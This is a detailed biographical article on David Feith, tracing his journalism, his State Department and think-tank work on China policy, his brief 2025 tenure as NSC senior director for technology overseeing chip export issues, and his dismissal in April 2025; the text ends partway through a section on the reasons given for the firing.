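# David Feith: from Wall Street Journal editorial writer to US national security posts

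## Journalism in New York and Hong Kong, 2010–2017

David Feith is an American writer and former government official who works on US policy toward China and on technology export controls. He began as a journalist. According to Hudson Institute's *David Feith*, his current employer's biography of him, he was an op-ed editor at The Wall Street Journal in New York from 2010 to 2013 and wrote editorials for the paper in Hong Kong from 2013 to 2017. He then spent four years at the State Department. He served until 2019 on the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary of state on long-term strategy, and then until 2021 as a deputy assistant secretary, an official who supervises several offices within a bureau. These dates come from CNAS's *David Feith*, the biography at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank where he became a fellow after leaving office. From January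 to April 2025 he was senior director for technology on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. By October 2025 he was a senior fellow at Hudson, a conservative think tank in Washington. He also co-founded Project Argus, a consultancy on technology and strategic competition, according to Capstone's *David Feith*, a profile from a research firm where he is a senior adviser.

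Export controls require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods or technology abroad. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them for goods with both civilian and military uses, and since October 2022 it has applied them to the most powerful AI chips. Developers need thousands of these chips to train and run a large AI model. The chips' computing power, or compute, limits how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, is American, so the US government can restrict what Chinese developers buy. Sellers must apply for a licence to ship China any chip that exceeds a performance threshold set by BIS, and BIS can refuse. Supporters of strict controls want to slow China's military and its AI industry. Opponents answer that under a ban American firms lose their Chinese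 sales and Chinese chipmakers gain a protected home market. Feith supports strict controls. His name comes up in these arguments because he held the NSC's technology post while a new administration was deciding which of its predecessor's chip rules to keep, and because he has since publicly pressed for tighter ones. His first public cause was the teaching of citizenship in American schools.

### Columbia and the civic-education project

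Feith earned a BA in history from Columbia University, probably in 2009, since he said in a January 2012 talk that he had been a senior on winter break exactly three years earlier. He was twice a Robert L. Bartley Fellow at the Journal. The fellowship, named after a former editor of the Journal's editorial page, places young writers with the paper's opinion staff. He later worked as an assistant editor at Foreign Affairs. AbeBooks' *David Feith*, an author's note from his early years at the Journal, gives this order.

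He also started an organisation, the Civic Education Initiative, though accounts of its origin differ a little. According to the AbeBooks note, he co-founded it in college. William Galston, the political scientist who hosted the January 2012 talk, also dated it to Feith's time at Columbia and remembered getting emails from him almost the day after. But in the transcript of the talk, Brookings Institution's *Teaching America* (2012), Feith said his book had launched the Initiative, which was by then based at Democracy Prep, a network of public schools. The Initiative may have begun as a student group and become a formal organisation after the book came out, which would fit all three accounts, but this is a guess.

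Feith edited *Teaching America: The Case for Civic Education*, a collection of essays that New York Journal of Books lists as released on 11 August 2011. New Books Network, which interviewed him about the book, traced the idea to his college dorm room and counted 23 contributors, including the former Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, the Republican senator Jon Kyl and the former Democratic senator Bob Graham. According to a Hoover Institution review, Feith used his introduction to call the crisis of civic education acute and ask for a major change in how schools teach the workings of government and the duties of citizens.

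He made the argument more fully at Brookings, saying that school reform had become the leading social cause of his generation but largely ignored preparing young people for informed citizenship. He cited Education Department figures showing that 75 per cent of high school seniors were not proficient in civics and 90 per cent were not proficient in US history. Six in ten could not place the Civil War in the right half-century. The gap between poor students and the rest was wider in civics than in maths or English, and he called ignorance on that scale "disenfranchising" because people who do not understand a political debate cannot influence it. He proposed that the Initiative send young speakers into schools to talk about immigration, business or military service. It also set a national goal that every high school graduate should be able to pass the US citizenship exam by 2026, the 250th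 anniversary of the Declaration of Independence.

The test scores support the claim that students knew little. They give less support to Feith's further claim that civic ignorance makes political argument more uncivil. Galston, who was sympathetic, had raised the same possibility minutes earlier but called it a question, not an assertion. The book's contributors also disagreed with one another. The scholar Peter Levine, who wrote the closing chapter, described the book's implicit debates in a note titled *Teaching America*. They concerned whether factual knowledge matters more than democratic skills or values, and which values schools should teach.

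### Op-ed editor in New York, 2010–2013

When the book came out, Feith was an assistant editorial features editor, so he worked mostly on other people's articles. American newspapers publish three kinds of opinion writing, and the differences matter for working out what Feith himself thought. An op-ed is a signed article, usually by an outsider such as a senator or a professor. The newspaper's editor may commission it, cut it and query its facts, but the opinions are the signer's. A signed column or article by a staff member gives that person's own views. An editorial is unsigned and gives the newspaper's position. One person may draft it, but colleagues and superiors can reshape it before it appears.

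The op-eds that Feith edited therefore don't show his opinions, though they may reflect his taste. He also wrote under his own name in these years, mainly on education reform and foreign policy, according to AbeBooks. In May 2012 he interviewed H.R. McMaster, an army general known for his counterinsurgency campaign in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar, who became President Trump's national security adviser five years later. A hostile post on the blog emptywheel (2012) quotes the interview at length. Feith recounted McMaster's battlefield record and his book on the failure of Vietnam-era commanders to stand up to President Johnson, and asked him about corruption in Afghanistan. Near the end he turned to the future of American warfare, as Washington's attention moved from the Middle East to East Asia and to the air and sea power that the Pacific would require. The blogger read the interview as a plea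 for more war. The extracts hardly prove that, since most of the substance is McMaster's and an interviewer's questions don't necessarily show what he advocates. Feith moved to East Asia within about a year of the interview.

### Editorial writer in Hong Kong, 2013–2017

In Hong Kong, Feith wrote editorials on Asian economic and political affairs until he joined the State Department in 2017. By Hudson's dates, he was at the paper for about seven years, but Capstone's profile gives "almost a decade" on the Journal's editorial page. His two Bartley fellowships before 2010 may explain some of the difference, though Hudson's dates are safer to use.

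The largest story of those years, the Umbrella Movement, took place outside his office. At the end of August 2014, the Chinese government ruled that candidates in Hong Kong's 2017 election for chief executive, the head of the city's government, would first need majority support from a committee packed with Beijing's allies. Protesters who wanted a free choice of candidates occupied main roads. Hui (2015), in the Journal of Democracy, described two and a half months of notably disciplined protest, with volunteer first-aid teams and marshals, which ended when the authorities drove people off the streets without conceding the demand. She expected dissent to continue for years.

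It is hard to establish what Feith wrote about the protests, as *Britain's Betrayal of Hong Kong* (2014) shows. This editorial, which a blogger reposted on 23 September 2014, accused Beijing of breaking the promise of autonomy in its 1984 treaty with Britain, and accused London of staying silent about it. It cited a Chinese official's assurance in 1993 that the city's democratic development was its own affair, a reinterpretation in 2004 that required Beijing's prior approval for any reform, a refusal in 2007 to allow elections in 2012, and the August decision, which it compared to the vetting of candidates in Iran. It argued that Britain, as the only other party to the treaty, was the only country with legal standing to protest. The text has no byline, but the caption of a video beside it named "Editorial Page Writer David Feith" as the speaker, on what residents of Hong Kong needed to do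 to preserve their freedoms. Feith was therefore speaking for the page on the subject that week and may well have drafted the editorial, but the caption does not establish that he did, so no part of the text can safely be attributed to him.

On 10 April 2015, Feith spoke on a Hudson Institute panel in Washington about the legacy of the Hong Kong protests, the democracy movement and the future of uncensored media. *The Legacy of the Hong Kong Democracy Protests* (2015), Hudson's notice of the event, lists Libby Liu, president of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, as a fellow speaker and Michael Pillsbury, who ran Hudson's centre for Chinese strategy, as moderator. The notice does not give any speaker's position. Feith's place on the panel shows that Hudson, which he later joined, was already treating him as an authority on Hong Kong two years before he entered government.

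### Two signed articles on the South China Sea

The best evidence of Feith's own views of Beijing is a pair of signed articles about the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of the Philippines, Vietnam, Malaysia and others. Roilo Golez, a former Philippine national security adviser, copied both in full to his blog.

Feith published the first, *What Lies in the South China Sea*, in mid-October 2015, when the US Navy was about to sail through the disputed Spratly archipelago to show that Washington did not accept China's territorial claims there. The US government took no side on who owned the islands. Feith argued that this did not make all the claims equally good, and that China's was "dubious, often laughably so".

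Feith started with the U-shaped dashed line on the map that Beijing filed with the United Nations in 2009. The line comes from a 1947 map that China's Nationalist government drew in response to Japan's wartime claims. It had eleven dashes at first, then nine, and some official versions have ten. Beijing had never published coordinates for it or explained whether it claimed only the land inside the line or also the water and resources. Feith then turned to Beijing's claim of possession since ancient times. When France occupied several of the Spratlys in 1930, the Chinese government took three years to notice, and its consul in Manila had to ask American diplomats for a map. In 1935 the government listed 132 features as Chinese, with names translated or transliterated from Western atlases. It listed one of them, James Shoal, as a beach or sandbank, though the shoal is 70 feet under water and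 within about 50 miles of Malaysia. China still calls it the country's southernmost territory. Feith took this part from a book by the BBC reporter Bill Hayton and credited him.

A historical claim at sea requires that a state has exercised authority over the area and that other states have acquiesced. In Feith's account, China met neither condition. In July 2016 an international tribunal in The Hague agreed with much of this, finding no legal basis for Chinese historic rights to the resources inside the line. It did not rule on who owns the islands, so Feith's history does not settle that part of the dispute. Feith also did not apply the same test to the neighbours' claims.

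Feith based his policy advice on his view of Xi Jinping, who had taken power in 2012. He called Xi an "ambitious revisionist", more so than his predecessors, and likened him to Vladimir Putin. He thought Xi would press on as long as his neighbours were weak and the United States was unwilling to penalise him. A naval patrol was risky because China's response was unpredictable, but Feith judged that the harm from doing nothing was already growing as Chinese forces tightened their control of the sea.

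The second article, *The New Political Risk in the South China Sea*, appeared in May 2016, just after the Philippines had elected Rodrigo Duterte president. The Philippine government had brought the case before the tribunal in 2013 and was weeks from a verdict. Duterte had said that he did not believe in taking the dispute to a tribunal, and offered to set disagreements aside if China built his country a railway. Feith objected that Manila had already tried this twice. In 2004 President Gloria Arroyo made a secret deal with Beijing for joint oil exploration, including in waters that China had not claimed. The deal broke up the common front of Southeast Asian states and paralysed regional diplomacy for years. Her successor, Benigno Aquino, began in 2010 with friendly gestures, such as withdrawing his envoy from the Nobel ceremony for the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo. Chinese vessels soon chased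 a Philippine survey ship from Reed Bank, and in 2012 they occupied Scarborough Shoal.

Albert del Rosario, Aquino's foreign secretary, told Feith in 2015 that the Philippine and Chinese governments had agreed in writing to keep the maritime disputes apart from the rest of their relations. After Xi came to power, Chinese officials told Manila, "This is a different government." This account does not fit the dates well, because the confrontations at Reed Bank and Scarborough Shoal both came before Xi took over in late 2012. On Feith's own evidence, Xi sped up an existing policy. Feith did not predict what Duterte would do, and wrote only that Duterte "still needs convincing". In October 2016 Duterte went to Beijing and announced his separation from the United States.

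In these articles, Feith portrayed the Chinese government as a stronger power that keeps its claims vague, prefers to deal with its neighbours one at a time, treats their concessions as an invitation to ask for more, and keeps agreements only as long as it finds them useful. The Wire China's *David Feith on Trump 1.0 vs Trump 2.0 and China* (2026), the introduction to a later interview, credits him with stressing the ideological side of the China challenge. These articles contain little about ideology. He wrote that the dashed line had become a "sacred tenet" of the Communist Party, but he noted that the Party had inherited it from the Nationalists it overthrew, and he compared China with Putin's Russia, which is not a communist state. His remedies in 2015 and 2016 were naval patrols and closer military ties among China's neighbours and the United States, and he did not mention chips or export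 controls in either article.

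## The State Department and the Center for a New American Security, 2017–2024

Feith joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff in 2017. Its members write papers and speeches and comment on other offices' proposals. He worked on China and the Indo-Pacific, and a speaker biography from the US Chamber of Commerce lists a Superior Honor Award, a departmental commendation, for this work. According to the same biography, he helped launch the Indo-Pacific Business Forum, a conference that first met in Washington in July 2018 and was meant to steer American companies towards the region.

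His CNAS biography goes straight from this job, which ended in 2019, to deputy assistant secretary. In his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Investigating the Origins of COVID-19, Part 2* (2023), Feith said that when Covid broke out he was a senior adviser in the Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs "and then" a deputy assistant secretary there. So he joined the bureau as an adviser and became deputy assistant secretary after the outbreak began, most likely in 2020. He probably held the higher title for about a year, not the two years the biography suggests.

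In the second job he oversaw the Office of Multilateral Affairs and the Office of Regional and Security Policy, which together covered the South China Sea, relations with the ten-country Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), security cooperation, foreign aid programmes and budgets. He also represented the department in meetings with other agencies. His superior was David Stilwell, a retired air force general who was assistant secretary for the region.

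### The Indo-Pacific Strategy

The Indo-Pacific Strategy was the first Trump administration's policy for the region from India to the Pacific islands. Trump announced the goal of a "free and open Indo-Pacific" in Vietnam in November 2017. NSC staff then wrote a secret framework, which the White House declassified in January 2021. Its aims included preserving American primacy, building up India as a counterweight to China, and defending Taiwan and the other islands off China's coast. *U.S.-China Strategic Competition in South and East China Seas*, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, described the strategy as part of a "more confrontational overall approach toward China".

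Feith and his colleagues thought the Communist Party was fundamentally hostile to the United States. They argued for undoing policies and economic ties that dated from when earlier administrations hoped trade would make China richer and easier to live with. In 2023 testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Standing United Against the People's Republic of China's Economic Aggression*, he listed the tariffs, export controls, sanctions, and restrictions on investment and data transfers that the administration had tried. He admitted that officials had done little more than name the problem of economic coercion, meaning Beijing's use of trade to punish other governments.

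Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, who testified beside Feith, said the tariffs had little effect on trade, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's transcript of that hearing (2023). American investment in Chinese stocks and bonds rose by $780 billion between 2017 and 2020, despite the trade war. Congress had also tightened export controls in 2018, but BIS ignored the part that dealt with "foundational" technologies under both Trump and Biden.

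According to Feith's biographies, he "helped create" the strategy. This is plausible, since he worked on the Indo-Pacific while the administration was developing it, but no public document or colleague's account appears to credit him with any part of it. The 2018 framework came from the NSC, where Matt Pottinger, another former Journal writer, ran Asia policy. Pottinger (2023) thanked Feith for some of the insights in his own testimony to Congress, but these concerned an essay they had written together after leaving office. The best outside support for the claim is The Wire China's judgment, in the introduction to an interview with Feith, that he "played an important role" in making China policy more hawkish.

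### The 2020 statement on South China Sea claims

The clearest policy change in Feith's own area came on 13 July 2020. Until then, Washington had said that the 2016 tribunal ruling was binding on China and the Philippines, but had not itself said which Chinese claims were unlawful. As Brookings explained in *What did the US accomplish with its South China Sea legal statement*, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo aligned the United States with the tribunal that day and called China's claims to offshore resources across most of the sea "completely unlawful".

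*The Philippines' future floats in the West Philippine Sea*, a 2020 column in the Manila Bulletin, set out two of the details. The United States rejected any Chinese maritime claim within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast where it has the right to fish and drill. It also rejected Chinese claims to waters more than 12 nautical miles from the Spratly Islands, but still took no position on who owned the islands. The statement changed American policy but not international law, because the tribunal had already ruled and a foreign minister can't add to a judgment. If Chinese ships harassed a Philippine fishing boat or a Vietnamese drilling rig, the US government could now call this unlawful, and it had a stated reason to punish the companies involved.

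Stilwell raised that possibility the next day, saying "Nothing is off the table" when asked about sanctions (Pamuk and Brunnstrom, 2020, *U.S. Says Room for Sanctions in Response to China*). BIS soon put two dozen Chinese companies on its Entity List for helping to build up and militarise the disputed islands. Companies on the list cannot be sold controlled US goods without a licence. In September, Pompeo urged Southeast Asian governments to reconsider their own dealings with such firms, Asia Times reported in *US China trade barbs and blows via ASEAN* (2020), but few were eager to do so. The Philippines strongly supported the July statement, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs described the region's response as mixed in *What Does the US Statement on the South China Sea Mean*.

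If Feith already had his new title in July, he was responsible for South China Sea policy, and his offices would normally have drafted or cleared both Pompeo's statement and Stilwell's speech. He does not appear to have commented publicly on either at the time. In his statement, Pompeo singled out James Shoal, saying that no state could claim it. Feith had used the same example in his journalism in 2015 and may have suggested it, though anyone who followed the dispute closely would have known it.

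Feith approved of Stilwell's speech enough to quote two paragraphs of it to Congress in 2023. In them, Stilwell said that Beijing's "neo-imperial ways" were an essential feature of a "nationalist and Marxist-Leninist mindset", and that a student in Australia or a basketball manager in Houston could expect the same treatment as a Filipino fisherman. Stilwell put far more weight on ideology than Feith had in his own articles on the South China Sea.

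### The Wuhan fact sheet

Feith's role in another document is better established, because he described it to Congress. On 15 January 2021, five days before the administration ended, the State Department published a fact sheet about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a laboratory in the city where Covid first appeared. In February 2020, a colleague had told Feith about embassy cables from 2017 and 2018 that warned of safety problems at the laboratory, but by his own account he "initially shrugged". As of May, his bureau had no investigation under way.

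In November 2020 colleagues in the arms control bureau told Feith they had found new information in government databases and in unprocessed records from 2019. Pompeo agreed around Thanksgiving to publish what he could, and Feith was one of the working-level officials who settled the text of a fact sheet with the intelligence agencies in December. Its main claims were that several researchers at the institute had fallen ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms that fitted both Covid and ordinary seasonal illness, that the institute had not been open about its work on a bat virus 96.2 per cent similar to the one that causes Covid, and that it had done secret research for the Chinese military since at least 2017. The fact sheet did not say that the virus had come from the laboratory. Emails released by the U.S. State Department (2023) include a message from Stilwell to Feith and others about a magazine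 article on the lab-leak hypothesis, which fits Feith's account of his involvement.

Feith said that some colleagues had resisted because the US government had itself supported gain-of-function research, experiments that can make a virus more infectious or deadly, and they did not want to draw attention to such work in China. Christopher Ford, a former assistant secretary of state, had already given a different account of the department's quarrels in a June 2021 open letter, *The 'Lab-leak' inquiry at the State Department*. He wrote that the dispute was about getting the facts straight before Pompeo declared a natural origin "statistically" impossible or accused China of breaking the biological weapons treaty, and that nobody was trying to stop an investigation.

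These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ford was objecting to claims much stronger than any in the published text, while Feith was defending the decision to publish at all. In June 2023 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the illnesses neither supported nor refuted a laboratory origin, since many diseases could have caused the symptoms.

### Data and technology at CNAS

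After leaving the State Department, Feith became an adjunct senior fellow in CNAS's Indo-Pacific Security Program. Adjunct fellows usually work part-time, writing and testifying under a think tank's name while earning most of their living elsewhere. Feith was also a senior fellow at Securing America's Future Energy, an energy-security group, according to the notice for *World War Xi with David Feith* (2022), a podcast on China and the war in Ukraine. According to his Hudson biography, he also consulted for financial and corporate clients.

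Technology had become his main subject by late 2021. In *The Most Powerful Data Broker in the World Is Winning the War*, a New York Times article of 30 November 2021, he and Pottinger argued that data would fuel AI, economic strength and national power, and that China was winning the contest for it. They wrote that Chinese law kept the country's data at home while Chinese companies and hackers collected data from other countries. They also wrote that the Biden administration talked about the problem but had no visible strategy.

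In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Feith told the Washington Examiner that Biden needed a better balance between Asia and Europe. Lim (2022) reported in *Biden urged to strike better balance between Asia and Europe* that Feith complained the administration had been slow to act on parts of its Asia policy and had given others little substance. He advised Biden to appoint more senior officials with a background in Asia.

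Feith developed the data argument a year after the Times article, in testimony to a Senate Finance subcommittee, *Opportunities and Challenges for Trade Policy in the Digital Economy* (30 November 2022). He said that Chinese laws that took effect in 2017 gave the Party access to private data on Chinese networks, and that laws of 2021 gave it control over whether the data could leave. A foreign company could therefore be forced to break either Chinese or American law, for example if Washington ordered it to cut off cloud services to a Chinese body involved in human rights abuses. Chinese companies in the United States faced almost no limits on the data they sent home. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment, could stop a Chinese company from buying an American one, but not a hospital from sharing genetic data with a Chinese partner.

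He urged Congress to pass a law allowing a TikTok ban, because courts had blocked Trump's 2020 attempt under an existing statute. He also wanted the government to start controlling exports of health and genetic data, and the Commerce Department to start using its ICTS ("information and communications technology and services") power, which the Trump administration had set up in its last days and Biden had kept. It lets a panel led by Commerce investigate, change, block or unwind a deal that puts sensitive data or networks at risk. The power covered drones, data centres, mobile apps and AI, and according to Feith nobody had yet used it.

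The US government later did much of this. In February 2024 Biden ordered limits on bulk transfers of Americans' health, genetic and other sensitive data to China. In April Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and in June the Commerce Department issued its first outright ban under the ICTS power, though against a Russian antivirus company. Many others, including senators from both parties, also called for such measures, so it is hard to say how much Feith's testimony mattered.

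The other witnesses in the Senate Finance Committee's transcript of the hearing (2024) had different concerns. Joshua Meltzer, a trade scholar at Brookings, stressed what the United States gains when data moves freely. In his *Prepared Testimony of Joshua P. Meltzer* (2022) he noted that the country was the world's largest exporter of services that can be delivered online, exporting more than three times as much as Germany, and that many countries, China above all, restricted this trade. Patrick Woodall of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, wanted more regulation of both American and Chinese technology companies. Feith answered Meltzer's concern with a Japanese idea, "data free flow with trust", under which democracies would exchange data freely with one another and limit what they sent to China. He conceded that this would be hard to carry out. It also requires governments to agree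 on whom to trust, and Feith complained that Europe was angrier with American technology companies than with Chinese ones.

On the day of the hearing, Foreign Affairs published *Xi Jinping in His Own Words* (2022), by Pottinger, Matthew Johnson and Feith. They argued that Xi wanted to replace the system of nation states with a new order that had Beijing at the top. They expected the "balance of dependence" to decide the contest between China and the democracies, with whichever side needed the other less having the advantage. Xi's speeches to party officials are better evidence of what he wants them to believe than of what China will be able to do.

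### Economic coercion and a critic's answer

Feith turned this idea into a policy proposal in his May 2023 testimony. He said China was trying to become a "super-OPEC", a single country with the control over chips and green-energy materials that the oil exporters' cartel once had over oil. He thought "containment" was unrealistic because the two economies traded so much. He instead proposed "constrainment", in which the United States and its allies would accept continued trade with China but make sure that China depended on them more than they depended on it. He wanted a formal investigation of Chinese coercion under US trade law, a permanent allied body to prepare joint penalties, and less reliance on Chinese batteries and solar panels.

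He called the semiconductor export controls that BIS issued in October 2022 a step in the right direction. He said that, if enforced, they could keep China from making advanced chips and so leave it dependent on foreign suppliers. This reasoning works well for the controls on chipmaking machines but less well for those on the chips themselves, since a country that can't buy a product doesn't depend on the seller for long. In 2023 chips were still one of many issues for Feith, but controls on them were central to his June 2026 Senate testimony, *AI and the American Dream*.

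Matthew Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another witness at the May 2023 hearing, disputed how well Chinese coercion worked. He and his colleagues had studied eight prominent cases over about 13 years and were most surprised by how ineffective it was. Coercion worked against Mongolia, which apologised for hosting the Dalai Lama, and the Philippines, though Duterte's election may also explain that outcome. It failed against Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and Lithuania. After China restricted its wine and coal, Australia moved closer to Washington and signed a defence pact with the United States and Britain in 2021. Reynolds therefore wanted to focus on quick help for the victims and new trade agreements.

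Feith had described the study fairly in his written testimony, and at the hearing he called it "really valuable", but he replied that its eight cases missed most of the coercion. He said that governments had done almost nothing about the persecution of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and that Hollywood studios and American executives were careful about what they said about China, because they all feared losing business. Representative Andy Kim, a Democrat, pointed out that the world had also struggled to stop the genocide in Darfur, where market pressure was not the main obstacle.

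Kim's objection is a good one. Fear of China surely explains some of the silence, but if every failure to confront Beijing counts as successful coercion, it is hard to imagine what would count as failure. Reynolds's cases can at least be checked, though they omit governments that gave in before Beijing made any threat.

Later in the hearing, Michael Waltz, a Republican congressman from Florida, asked Feith whether the Chinese Communist Party was in a cold war with the United States. Feith said it was, and cited Xi's own words to party leaders as evidence. Twenty months later, Waltz was Trump's national security adviser and had Feith on his staff.

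## The National Security Council technology post and his dismissal, January–April 2025

Feith's appointment became public on 13 January 2025, a week before Trump's second inauguration, when *Meet (some of) Trump’s senior NSC team* (Gramer, Lippman and Bazail-Eimil, 2025) reported that he would join the NSC as senior director for technology and national security. Waltz was filling the staff mainly with officials from Trump's first term and Republican aides from Congress. NSC staff don't need Senate confirmation, so senators had no confirmation hearing at which to ask Feith about his plans for chips.

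The same article, in a Politico newsletter, said Feith served in both the Pentagon and the State Department during Trump's first term, but the Pentagon part is probably wrong. Jewish Insider's *Trump's National Security Council staffs up* repeated the claim within days, and in April its *Top NSC staffers forced out after Trump meeting with Laura Loomer* called him a Pentagon alumnus. His biographies place him at the State Department in those years and list no Defense Department job. The only defense work mentioned in a University of California, San Diego profile, which gives his Hudson Institute title, is consulting for the US Air Force. Reporters may have mistaken the consulting for a Pentagon post, or confused him with his father, Douglas Feith, who was the Pentagon's top policy official from 2001 to 2005.

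### What a senior director does

According to his Hudson Institute biography, Feith's full title was special assistant to the president and senior director for technology and national security. "Special assistant to the president" is a White House rank, below assistant and deputy assistant, and the rest of the title describes his job.

The NSC staff's main task is to get the departments to agree on a policy, or to put their disagreement clearly before the president. Julia Curlee, acting senior director for intelligence programmes when Trump took office, described the system in Lawfare (Curlee 2026, *The Purge*). A senior director chairs the lowest committee, where officials at about assistant secretary level work out the options. The deputy national security adviser chairs the next committee up, the national security adviser chairs the cabinet-level committee, and the president chairs the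 council itself. For a new chip rule, the senior director for technology would normally bring in the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, find out where they disagreed, and send the options up.

He could not issue the rule, because that is BIS's job, and he could not overrule a department that objected. Under Trump's memorandum of 20 January 2025 on the NSC, a department that disliked a decision by the deputies had three business days to appeal in writing to senior White House staff, according to the law firm Akin's client note, *President Trump Changes National Security Council to Align with New Priorities* (2025). The memorandum also left the commerce secretary off the list of council members, though Akin expected Waltz to invite Commerce to meetings on export controls.

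Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in November 2026 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled curbs on Nvidia's sales to China, although their sources said Trump had approved action three times.

Feith also held the job while the council's staffing and meetings were disrupted. On 22 January Waltz's chief of staff told about 160 career officials on loan from other departments to go home and come in only if called, according to Fortune's *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home* (2025). Curlee writes that the new senior directors for China, the Middle East and Russia tried to restart their committee meetings within weeks, but that the White House chief of staff had the meetings suspended and they could not resume without the personal approval of Stephen Miller, the homeland security adviser. Curlee, who lost her job in April, is a harsh critic of these changes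 and does not mention technology meetings. If Feith's committee was also suspended, he would have had to rely on personal contacts and papers sent to Waltz.

*Who's Who on Trump's National Security Council?* (Institute for Global Affairs, 2025) points out that the NSC publishes no staff chart and that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover White House files. Almost everything known about Feith's ten weeks in office therefore comes from reporters and their unnamed sources.

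### The issues on his desk

The Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. The rule let close allies buy unlimited advanced chips, barred sales to China and other "countries of concern", and capped sales to most other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Companies had until 15 May to comply, so the new administration had to decide by then whether to keep the rule. The Commerce Department dropped it on 13 May, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by Senate Banking Democrats on Trump's dealings with the Emirates. Feith had been gone for almost six weeks, and no public account appears to link him to the decision.

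The H20 was the best AI chip that American companies could still legally sell to China. Nvidia had designed it to stay within BIS's limits, and it was good at inference, or running a model after training. Demand rose after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong chatbot in January 2025, and in February Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called for controls on the chip. Feng and Allyn (2025), in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia’s ‘H20’ chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, reported for NPR that officials had been preparing such controls for months. Chinese firms expected the controls and bought $16 billion worth of H20s in the first three months of the year. Feith may well have worked on the controls, since they fell within his subject and officials were preparing them during his time in office. But Feng and Allyn do not mention him, and they attribute part of the delay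 in the controls to a shortage of staff at BIS.

Feith's part in the argument over the Emirates is much clearer. The New York Times described it on 15 September 2025 in an investigation that was part of the paper's Pulitzer-winning work. The Emirates wanted chips for G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. G42 had worked closely with Chinese technology firms. The Biden administration had allowed it only a small number of advanced chips, through a deal with Microsoft that restricted their use.

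In March 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon came to Washington to ask for far more. Lutnick visited him, and Trump hosted him for dinner at the White House. Several officials, including some on the NSC staff, wanted to tighten the export rules instead, mainly to keep the chips away from China. Feith pushed what he and his colleagues called the "America First" chips plan, which would have restricted foreign access to the most advanced chips for at least a year. At CNAS he had focused mostly on what China itself could buy, but this plan would also have limited sales to US partners. It may have been meant to replace the Diffusion Rule, though the Times does not link the two.

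The fourth issue was TikTok. Trump had delayed the ban required by the 2024 law while he looked for a buyer for the app's American business, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. According to Fortune (2025), Vice President JD Vance and Waltz were among the officials working on a sale. Kayla Tausche of CNN said on television on 4 April that Feith had been among the NSC staff helping with it (PBS, *What's behind Trump's abrupt firing of NSA leadership?*, 2025). This was one reporter's passing remark, and she did not say what he did. But Feith had asked Congress for a law of this kind in 2022, so it would be surprising if he had not been involved.

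The failure of the TikTok deal had little to do with the firings, though Tausche mentioned them together. Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April. Chmielewski, Shepardson and Slodkowski report in *TikTok deal put on hold after China objects over tariffs, sources say* that China then indicated it would not approve the sale. Trump extended the deadline by 75 days and said that China would have approved the deal "in 15 minutes" if he had cut the tariffs a little. ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business in January 2026, and MGX, an Emirati investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, took 15 per cent.

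### The dismissal, 2–3 April 2025

On Wednesday 2 April, Trump met Laura Loomer in the Oval Office for about half an hour. Loomer is a far-right activist who has promoted conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks, and she often travelled with Trump during his 2024 campaign. According to *Trump fires NSC officials day after far-right activist Laura Loomer raises concerns* (Lee, Madhani and Miller, 2025), Vance, Waltz, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Sergio Gor, the head of the Presidential Personnel Office, also attended, and people familiar with the meeting said Loomer urged Trump to purge staff she considered disloyal. She had already complained that Waltz had shut her out of vetting his staff and relied too much on "neocons". Neoconservatives are the Republicans most willing to use military force abroad, and many of them backed the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

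On Thursday 3 April, news organisations reported that the White House had fired Feith; Brian Walsh, the senior director for intelligence; and Thomas Boodry, the senior director for legislative affairs, who had worked for Waltz in Congress. Jewish Insider reported that the White House had also fired Maggie Dougherty, who handled international organisations, and her whole team. Late that night Trump removed General Timothy Haugh, the director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The dismissals may have begun on Wednesday, the date Curlee gives for her own.

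Reports differed on how many people were dismissed. Lee and colleagues reported at least three senior officials and several lower-ranking aides, while The Hill's *National Security Council staffers fired in wake of Trump meeting* listed three senior officials and at least two junior ones. Camino Gonzalez (2025), in *Trump purges several national security advisers*, cited a New York Times count of six, with others reassigned by the White House. The Forward's *Trump fires national security officials, reportedly at urging of Laura Loomer* put the number as high as ten, a figure Jewish Insider attributed to Axios. The Times still gave six in its September investigation, so six is probably the safest number for outright dismissals. The higher count may include people who only changed jobs, or Dougherty's team.

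On his plane that Thursday, Trump told reporters that Loomer had nothing to do with the firings, according to CBS News' *Trump National Security Council staffers purged, U.S. officials say*. He said his administration would always let people go if it didn't like them, or if they couldn't do the job or "may have loyalties to somebody else". But he also called Loomer a "very good patriot" and said he sometimes listened to her recommendations. Loomer seemed to take credit when she wrote on X about "the NSC officials I reported to President Trump", and the timing makes Trump's denial hard to believe.

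### The reasons people gave

The NSC's spokesman refused to discuss personnel, so the reported reasons come from other people. Jewish Insider's sources said that Loomer had given Trump examples of staff members' past political opposition to him. Dougherty, for instance, had worked for Nikki Haley, who ran against Trump for the 2024 Republican nomination. Nobody seems to have produced a similar example about Feith.

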